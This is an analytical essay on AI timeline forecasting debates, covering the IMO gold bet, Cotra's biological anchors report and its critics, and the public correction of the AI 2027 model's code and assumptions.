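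On 19 July 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI had announced that an experimental model had reached gold level on that year's problems. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked through two exam sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind announced an officially graded gold-medal score two days later. OpenAI's model did not solve problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, so it reached gold without achieving the harder feat to which Christiano had given a 4% chance.

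Yudkowsky did slightly better on this question. If his forecast was exactly 16%, he gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did (8%), for a likelihood ratio of 2 in his favour. Christiano had agreed in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky one bit of "epistemic credit", a bit being the information in a fair coin toss. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1. A commenter under Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* expressed the same idea in play money, with both men starting on equal sums and Yudkowsky ending with twice as much influence if he won. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or only about 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

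The bet was also a weak test of takeoff speed, because both men's views allowed for AI becoming good at mathematics by 2025. Christiano had written beforehand that an early gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so he treated the result mainly as evidence about timelines. AI systems had already reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* cautioned that the baseline was high and that some results might generate hype without being very informative. Going from silver to gold in a year looks like the steady progress Christiano expected, though the gold came sooner than he thought likely.

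### How biological anchors produced a date

Ajeya Cotra wrote her report on biological anchors at Open Philanthropy, a large donor since renamed Coefficient Giving, and posted it on LessWrong in 2020 as a draft for comment. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. The Industrial Revolution also made the economy grow about ten times faster. Her definition is much more demanding than many definitions of AGI.

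Her calculation had four steps:

1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many more a transformative system would need, so she used several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight.
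2. She estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. She forecast how much computation the best-funded project could afford each year, based on falling prices and growing budgets.
4. For each year, she worked out the probability that the affordable amount would cover the requirement.

The guesses in the first step are the anchors. A commenter on the 2025 LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* collected Cotra's assumptions about each one.

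| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trained on tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, trained on tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
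| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, trained on tasks lasting up to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The highest and lowest medians differ by a factor of ten trillion. Such a wide range can still produce usable dates, because affordable computation grows exponentially. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold every 1.8 years and reaches the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. An anchor requiring a thousand times more computation would take only another five and a half years.

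This simplified version gives an earlier date than Cotra's full model, which also included the most demanding anchors and limited how long budgets could grow at that pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She gave 2050 as her own median.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a long essay written mostly as an imaginary dialogue. He argued that engineers and evolution use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other needed. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He expected the first AGI to come from a method that Cotra's model didn't describe,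 and suspected that systems built like GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the date forecast in Cotra's 2020 report. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that people always forecast AI about 30 years ahead, and pointed out that Cotra's forecast fit it. He suggested that the model's many adjustable parameters had let her arrive at a number that already felt reasonable.

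Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, had defended the report a month earlier in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). He accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful as a soft upper limit. He argued that by the year brute force became affordable, somebody would probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. An unforeseen method would therefore make AI arrive earlier than Cotra's estimate, so the possibility of one was not a reason to ignore the estimate.

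In a direct reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky added that Cotra had explicitly discussed new methods. He also thought Moravec had done well for someone forecasting in 1988, when most people considered human-level AI too remote to think about. As for Platt's law, Karnofsky's own median was 2060, 40 years after the report, while others who had read it expected transformative AI within 15 years. One commenter fitted a line to past AI forecasts and found that it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for a report written in 2020. After he dropped every forecast later than 2100, the fit seemed more consistent with the law, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He had tested the law against data, but the result depended on which old forecasts he counted.

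Karnofsky's strongest argument in his reply, that biological anchors give an upper limit on when AI will arrive, also conceded the most. An upper limit is useful against people who think AI is centuries away, but, as Karnofsky acknowledged, it gives someone who already expects AI in 2030 on other grounds no reason to expect it later. Yudkowsky's best answer was that the limit holds only if the brute-force method would work at all, which he doubted. Neither man announced a new forecast. In his reply, Karnofsky didn't revise his November 2021 figures, which put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

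Scott Alexander then explained the report and the dispute to the much larger readership of Astral Codex Ten. He noted that there was already a "small cottage industry" of summaries, including one by Karnofsky, and expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Alexander said that the report had moved his own view by more than literally zero, but did not say by how much. Readers who came across several of these summaries risked double counting the evidence, because every 2052 estimate they saw came from the same spreadsheet.

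### The revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She explained on LessWrong that she had lowered the bar for what counted, because AI that could do most AI research would be enough to bring about the larger change. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, without any major failure, and she now allowed for progress in AI attracting more money and speeding up further research. She made all of these changes within her framework, without conceding Yudkowsky's claim that brains are the wrong place to start.

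Her colleague Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in 2023. He added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Someone who had helped engineer Davidson's model wrote in *Contradict my take* that its basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, the month of Yudkowsky's essay, so the model is unlikely to have been a response to the critics. Davidson spent the following year adding features and collecting feedback.

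Other people changed Cotra's inputs and got very different answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, recalled setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky took this as confirmation of his complaint that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing parameters to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that cause and effect were hard to separate. Both can be partly right. Two people with different dates could use the spreadsheet to see which inputs they disagreed about, even though it could not establish the correct date.

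In a later LessWrong comment, Cotra wrote that AI agents were still useless to her, and that she could not tell whether this was a sign that impressive benchmark results would fail to speed up real work. She was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it didn't matter much. Readers who deferred to Cotra at that point were therefore partly deferring to her friends and colleagues.

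### What held up and what failed

Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 and concluded that most of Cotra's unusual assumptions had held. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, companies had built the data centres she expected, and she had been close on both budgets and prices. Even the strange anchors had little effect on the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor gives nearly the same results.

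Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more productive per year. In a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, John Crox used later estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the gain at about 200%. Computation itself also grew somewhat faster than Cotra had forecast, partly because companies trained their models for longer. Together, these differences raise the growth of effective computation from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. At the higher rate, the simplified calculation above reaches the medium-horizon anchor in about 11 years instead of 21. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's full model, the predicted date for AGI was 2030.

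Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. That adjustment explains only part of the error, since halving every 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year, still far below 200%. Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found the simple gains.

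Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted the warning in a critique soon afterwards and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. But he raised this almost as an aside to his main argument, which was that her conclusion depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power. Marius Hobbhahn later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that using single values instead of ranges for key quantities made the model overconfident. The blogs did identify the weakest parameter, but most of the attention went to the anchors and to Moore's law, which turned out to matter much less.

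By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error but wrong about its most likely source. No new paradigm has replaced the methods that Cotra extrapolated, and those methods went far beyond GPT-3. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 even if current methods proved slow, because researchers would then look for better ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right.

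All of these verdicts compare one forecast with another, since transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander considers Cotra's original date no longer plausible because current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That range is roughly right for the circles he writes about, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would still put the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2065. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out on the EA Forum that a median near 2050 remains reasonable for AI that raises economic growth tenfold, and gave his own median as 2045. Cotra's estimates of growth in computation, unlike her date, have already been tested against data, and they failed.

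### Did the forecasts affect grants?

In December 2025, the debate turned from timelines to funding when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claimed that bad forecasts had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. His examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and a report in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these views would affect his institute's chances of a grant. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had ever controlled substantial funds, and said that internal discussion of such views would not count.

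Yudkowsky believed that his 2021 essay had "roughly zero impact or effect" on Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had read the essay closely enough to answer it at length, but nobody in the replies named a grant, policy or forecast that had changed because of it.

People disagreed more about whether Cotra's report had affected grants. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that, around 2020, the organisation's view was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But he argued in *Contradict my take* that these numbers made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders and researchers, he said, preferred to plan for early AI because they thought they could do more good if it came soon. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than its published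 medians implied.

Suppose a donor sees a 10% chance that AI arrives early and a 90% chance that it arrives late. She can fund a project that helps only in the early case or one that helps only in the late case. She should choose the first if it would do more than nine times as much good when it helps as the second would. If her probability of early AI rises to 20%, the first project needs to do only four times as much good. She may never use the median forecast, but her choice depends on the probability of early AI, especially when the projects are near the threshold.

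The best evidence that forecasts mattered comes from 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Without that belief, he said, AI risk would probably still be a focus area, but a lower priority. The statement supports the view that Open Philanthropy acted on the possibility of early AI, and it shows that a forecast helped set priorities. Cotra's report came four years later, so it can't have prompted the statement.

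Karnofsky also commented in the 2025 thread. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he accepts that his old timelines may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he does not accept that bad forecasts led to bad decisions. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted less policy work and looser spending.

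Yudkowsky worried instead that a donor who says AI is probably decades away, but offers money just in case, may attract researchers who agree and teach the rest not to voice disagreement. The Berkeley researcher, however, remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to tell him their opinion on a question, to keep grantees from adapting to it. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that publicity would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If that memory is accurate, the public forecasts of the period made the organisation seem less concerned about short timelines than some of its advisers were.

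The Oxford part of Yudkowsky's claim fared worse. On the EA Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord shared results from an exercise he had run in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people had drawn curves of their AGI forecasts without seeing one another's. Their median years were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. This was some of the strongest evidence offered in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, because it came from written records made before the dispute. The forecasts disprove the idea that everyone in Oxford thought AGI was far off, though eight people can't represent everyone there.

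Most of the evidence about grants is weaker than Ord's. It consists of memories from several years earlier by people with a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money, and Open Philanthropy's defenders had worked for it, taken its grants or shared its outlook. Nobody compared the grants with what a donor who expected AI by 2030 would have funded. On balance, the replies make it unlikely that Cotra's median directly controlled technical grants, but they don't show whether the median affected which researchers applied, how much Open Philanthropy spent in total, or what it was willing to say in public.

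### What dated posts can establish

Dated posts are most useful for ruling causes out. Yudkowsky's essay can't have prompted a model that was already in a spreadsheet, and Cotra's report can't have set priorities in 2016. The posts also record the reasons people gave before they knew how events would turn out. Those reasons are better evidence than recollections, but they are incomplete. Christiano could name the facts that took him from 4% to 8%, while Kokotajlo could not fully say whether his model or his intuition had changed first, even with his own spreadsheet to consult.

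Dated posts can't show what people would have believed without the debate. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in the two years after her report, a period that included Yudkowsky's essay and much progress in AI. Machine-learning researchers, most of whom presumably never read the essay, also moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task went from about 2060 in 2022 to 2042 in December 2024. This suggests that progress in AI would have moved Cotra's forecast earlier even without the debate, but it doesn't show by how much. To measure the debate's effect, someone would have had to record the forecasts of similar people before it began, then keep some of them from reading it.

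## Case history: the public correction of the AI 2027 model

The correction of AI 2027 was closer to an experiment than the dispute over Cotra's report, because AI 2027's authors had published their forecasting model as code. When critics found errors, the authors could fix them, run the model again and see how far the forecast date moved.

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with five research supplements. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said that he and his colleagues had found no good scenario that really tried to play events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The authors say the timelines supplement, which was meant to show that 2027 was a plausible date, never went viral.

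### How the model produced a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods, called time-horizon extension and benchmarks-and-gaps.

Time-horizon extension extrapolates METR's trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* jokes about its authors being accused of extending straight lines on graphs, but calls a straight line a great place for a forecast to start. In April 2025 the forecasters estimated that the time horizon, at 80% success, was 15 minutes and doubling every 4.5 months. They also had to choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, who made the forecast with Lifland, chose about a month and a half of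 work. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limits of METR's tasks.

The model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves it, and adds a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the code repeatedly draws them at random from a range and reports the spread of dates. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Most of the remaining probability went to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long.

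The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts with RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on the test, and then how much longer it will be before they can handle month-long projects. It then adds time for the gaps between a good score and real work, such as the greater complexity of a company's code. With the forecasters' middle estimates, the gaps alone add about two years.

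With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon-extension model gave a median arrival date of August 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave December 2028. Lifland's own median, after considering what the models left out, was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In the story, the coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all of these medians. The authors had built the story around 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year.

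### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, posted a long critique of the timelines model on Substack, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He had worked through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and asked Lifland to check his draft for factual errors. He mainly criticized the model's superexponential curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The table shows the consequences, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out any help from AI in research.

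| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16 | 8 years | 72 months | 37 months |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 months | 43 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, it makes little difference whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of eight years or 134,000 years. The starting horizon also makes little difference. When a Reddit user cut it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. In a later comment, titotal asked what could take an AI system from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, as the curve implies. Computing power and training data hardly change in five weeks, and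 the model accounts for AI's help with research separately.

The authors replied that the nanosecond test was unfair. They think doublings get quicker because AI systems become more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a reasonable defence of their forecast, which always started at 15 minutes. It also means the code let users combine inputs that don't belong together.

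AI 2027 gave two arguments that the time horizons of AI systems would grow faster than exponentially. The first relied on METR's practice of measuring a task by how long it takes people. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its time horizon, so if a finite amount of computation can produce such a system, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second was that long projects mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can manage a year-long project should need little more to manage a two-year one. titotal doubted the second argument because a week-long job can often be done by following tutorials while a year-long one takes experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

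Even if both of the authors' arguments are right, they give little evidence of when the acceleration begins. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial for tasks of weeks to months, far above the 15 minutes at which the model could start it. The data can't settle the question. When titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points, the fits were almost equally good, but one curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors liked this demonstration and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

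The AI 2027 team admitted that they had not fully developed their thinking about superexponential growth when they published. But after more thought, they had moved away from titotal's position, and they now believed they should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%.

### A bug in the research speed-up

titotal had more success with the part of the model that lets AI speed up AI research. It multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that starts at about 1.1 in 2025, meaning 10% faster than without AI, and rises to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran the calculation backwards to see what it implied about the past. For 2022 he got a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down by 40%. Jurkovic had written that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in those years.

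The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between 1.1 and 8.5. It made the whole factor grow by a constant percentage. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow that way, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give:

- published code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- intended formula: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The published model therefore had research running at three times its normal speed at a point where Lifland had intended slightly less than twice. The intended formula also never gives a speed multiplier below 1, however far back one runs it.

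With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched METR's past measurements much better and the exponential one matched them worse. The authors called the good match largely luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. They wrote that they would have found the bug themselves if they had done so.

### Where the write-up and the code differed

According to the write-up, the authors had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI systems would match the best humans. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal found that the simulation used each forecaster's personal estimate instead of this fit. Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026, while Lifland's ended in January 2031.

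The authors denied misrepresenting anything, since they had used the fit to inform their estimates, but they rewrote the passage to make this clear. titotal had also wrongly written that the personal estimates were missing from the write-up, when they were in one of its tables. He corrected his post and apologised.

The scenario also included a curve of rising time horizons that didn't come from the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, had shared versions of it when new AI systems came out and suggested that the results seemed to support their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". Lifland told titotal that the curve only gave a rough sense of the model. Months later the authors discovered that the curve had a bug of its own. They apologised, but thought titotal had exaggerated the problem. The curve rose faster during 2025 than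 a typical run of the model, so they argued that the new systems would have looked like stronger support if they had plotted the model itself. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but comparing new results with the curve did not test the model's forecast.

titotal persuaded the authors to drop one argument completely. They had noted that companies now release AI systems sooner after training than they used to, and had taken this as a sign of accelerating progress. But if older systems waited longer for release, they existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so the advance from them to today's systems took longer than it seems.

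The authors' replies to his smaller points were mixed.

| titotal's criticism | The authors' reply |
|---|---|
| The starting time horizon should be uncertain | Plausible, but it would hardly change the result |
| The model has too many parameters for so little data | Simpler is better, but leaving factors out would mean adjusting for them by intuition |
| The highest possible RE-Bench score is a guess | A reasonable one, based on METR's estimates and human scores |
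| The RE-Bench step serves no purpose | Mostly agreed; the next model leaves it out |
| The forecast is too certain | True to some extent |

### How far the date moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment soon after the critique appeared. They awarded titotal $500 under their bounty programme for critics, and wrote that his points were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later crossed out that claim and added that the resulting changes might well move the median significantly.

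In their full reply, in late 2025, the authors reported that fixing only the bug in the research speed-up made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the changes together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Those changes also addressed problems raised by another critic, Peter Johnson, who received $500 as well, and included some improvements of the authors' own, which had a relatively small effect. The bug that titotal found accounts for roughly a third of the 27-month shift, though his other comments influenced the authors in ways they couldn't measure.

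All of these figures describe time-horizon extension with Lifland's inputs and don't measure how much anyone's beliefs changed. Lifland's median had been 2030 from the start, so the corrections mostly brought his model closer to what he already thought. Readers who had accepted the August 2027 date without question had the most to learn from the correction, but nobody measured how many of them heard about it.

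Even with dated documents and public code, outsiders also can't fully tell which changes the critique prompted and which addressed problems the authors had already noticed. Lifland put a revised model online in June 2025, with medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two methods. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, described it as a response to a draft of titotal's post. But the revision was dated May, and titotal said he had written most of the post before seeing it.

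### Is a weak model better than none?

The technical points reflected a deeper disagreement about what such a model is for. titotal did not object to people playing with "shoddy toy models", but he had seen some people base life decisions on AI 2027. He wanted models to be backed by strong theory or a good match with data before anyone relied on them, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

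Lifland answered that nobody can avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Law school, for example, takes a lot of time and money now for benefits over several decades. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to attend, because it is speculative, is acting as if it were far away. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

People can win arguments with a precise-looking number that they would have lost with an honest guess. An EA Forum commenter brought up *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians cited to justify austerity before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

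One LessWrong commenter wrote that he had never put much weight on AI 2027's technical analysis and had updated only on the fact that these particular authors had these intuitions. After finding that they had chosen many of the model's inputs by feel, he considered it much weaker evidence than a plain extrapolation would have been. Because he had deferred to the authors' judgment, an error in the code gave him less to reconsider than it gave readers who had trusted the graphs.

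Lifland agreed that the write-up should have said more about its reliance on judgement. He hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that people outside the rationalist community (the circle around LessWrong) would dismiss the forecast as useless, and he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. The authors later added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

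### Would a journal have done better?

Almost everyone praised the substance of titotal's critique, but Zvi thought its title, which called the timeline models "bad", was harsher than the details justified. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, defended the word. He argued that titotal had already dealt with the authors in private and was now telling a wider public, many of whom read only the title, that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Zvi replied that he would have hoped for a goal other than lowering AI 2027's status.

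The economist Tyler Cowen had said for years that people who warn of AI catastrophe should submit their work to traditional peer review, and he wrote that the episode vindicated him. Zvi thought it showed the opposite. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. The authors had published their reasoning and code, a stranger had criticized both in detail, and the authors had thanked him, paid him and fixed the mistakes.

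One of Zvi's readers objected that peer review should come before publication, because most people who will ever read AI 2027 had read it before anyone corrected it. Another pointed out that a journal editor chooses referees independently of the authors and decides whether their changes are good enough. The AI 2027 authors, by contrast, decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. The same reader added that most people couldn't check the model and would assume from the pages of supplementary research that the authors knew what they were doing.

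The case gives some support to both online criticism and formal peer review. The write-up contained almost no equations, so a referee who read only the text could not have found the bug. titotal found it because the authors had released the code and he had the skill and patience to run it backwards. According to the authors, hundreds of people had given feedback on the scenario before publication, but the bug remained. However, a referee could have asked whether the model fitted the past, and the authors say that test would have exposed the problem.

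Open review was not especially fast. The critique came more than two months after AI 2027, and the full reply about six months after that. The fastest conferences take about three months, a delay Hobbhahn complained about. The main advantage of publishing before review was that the argument reached people early, which is also the main drawback if the argument is wrong.

titotal had been happy to ignore AI 2027 until a video about it got millions of views. Zvi concluded that authors who want peer review should attract views first. If review depends on popularity, a little-read forecast with the same bug might never be checked, and a popular one will have misled many people by the time somebody checks it. Authors could also pay a few outsiders to attack the code before release and keep the bounty open afterwards.

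### Later revisions

The forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

| Date | Direction | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, online in June | A year or two later | New method; Zvi also credits criticism |
| December 2025 | About 3–5 years later than the AI 2027 models | New method, with a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| January 2026 | No new forecast | Correction of press reports |
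| April 2026 | Earlier | New data, in a regular quarterly review |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Better method and more evidence |
| November 2026 | Much earlier | New data, mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The rows don't all describe the same event. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December revision, replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", which fully automates coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The stated reason for the December change concerns the part of the model where titotal had found the bug, so his critique may have contributed to the change. The 2026 revisions came mostly from new evidence about AI.

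News coverage made the December delay look larger than it was. *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed errors in the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some had reported that the authors were once confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Several had compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and the rest later, her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A journalist who compares the two will report a three-year delay even though her forecast has not changed. Several outlets also presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently.

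Zvi, a close reader, mistakenly wrote in June 2025 that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and a footnote on the site said so.

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. According to Apolo, a technology vendor that summarised the results on its blog, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on an important coding benchmark and AI's boost to AI research were both lower than predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions had come true, and OpenAI's annual revenue had passed the roughly $18 billion in the scenario. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace throughout, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028. That estimate is rough, because progress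 accelerates in the scenario and Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own predictions.

Early data on the time horizon had been ambiguous. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Between the two release dates, the horizon was doubling every seven months, much more slowly than the AI 2027 model assumed. In their reply to a critique about calculation errors, the authors also measured from the model's publication on 1 April and got about four months. The dates they gave imply 5.3 months, so the four-month figure seems to be a calculation error.

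The faulty model's date of August 2027 is now closer to the authors' November 2026 forecast than the corrected model's date of November 2029. This doesn't excuse the bug, because a model can produce an accurate date when its errors happen to offset something its authors left out. If their current forecast is right, the public criticism improved the model's reasoning but moved its date further from the truth. If progress stalls, the correction will look like an improvement to both the reasoning and the date.

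### Agreement on policy without agreement on dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of their best-known opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through the economy over decades, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

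The five agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem and that AI systems should not yet control critical infrastructure. They supported more transparency and outside auditing of AI companies, and wanted governments to build the expertise to follow what those companies were doing. They also agreed that AGI might not arrive within the decade, and that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

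The five agreed on policies such as outside audits, but a study that looked only at their forecast dates would have recorded a failed debate. Audits make sense both to someone who expects AGI in 2028 and wants to catch dangerous systems, and to someone who expects decades of ordinary technology and wants to hold companies to account. It is less clear that talking to each other changed anyone's mind. Nobody had asked the five about these policies beforehand, so their statement may have revealed an agreement that already existed.

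## Surveys of whom forecasters defer to

Few people say where their AI timelines come from as frankly as the LessWrong commenter who had relied on the intuitions of AI 2027's authors. In October 2022, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, the researcher Sam Clarke set up a short survey on this question and advertised it on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. Clarke asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Respondents could also name themselves, meaning that they relied on their own independent impression.

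### Whom people named

In Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else when asked whom they defer to. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four.

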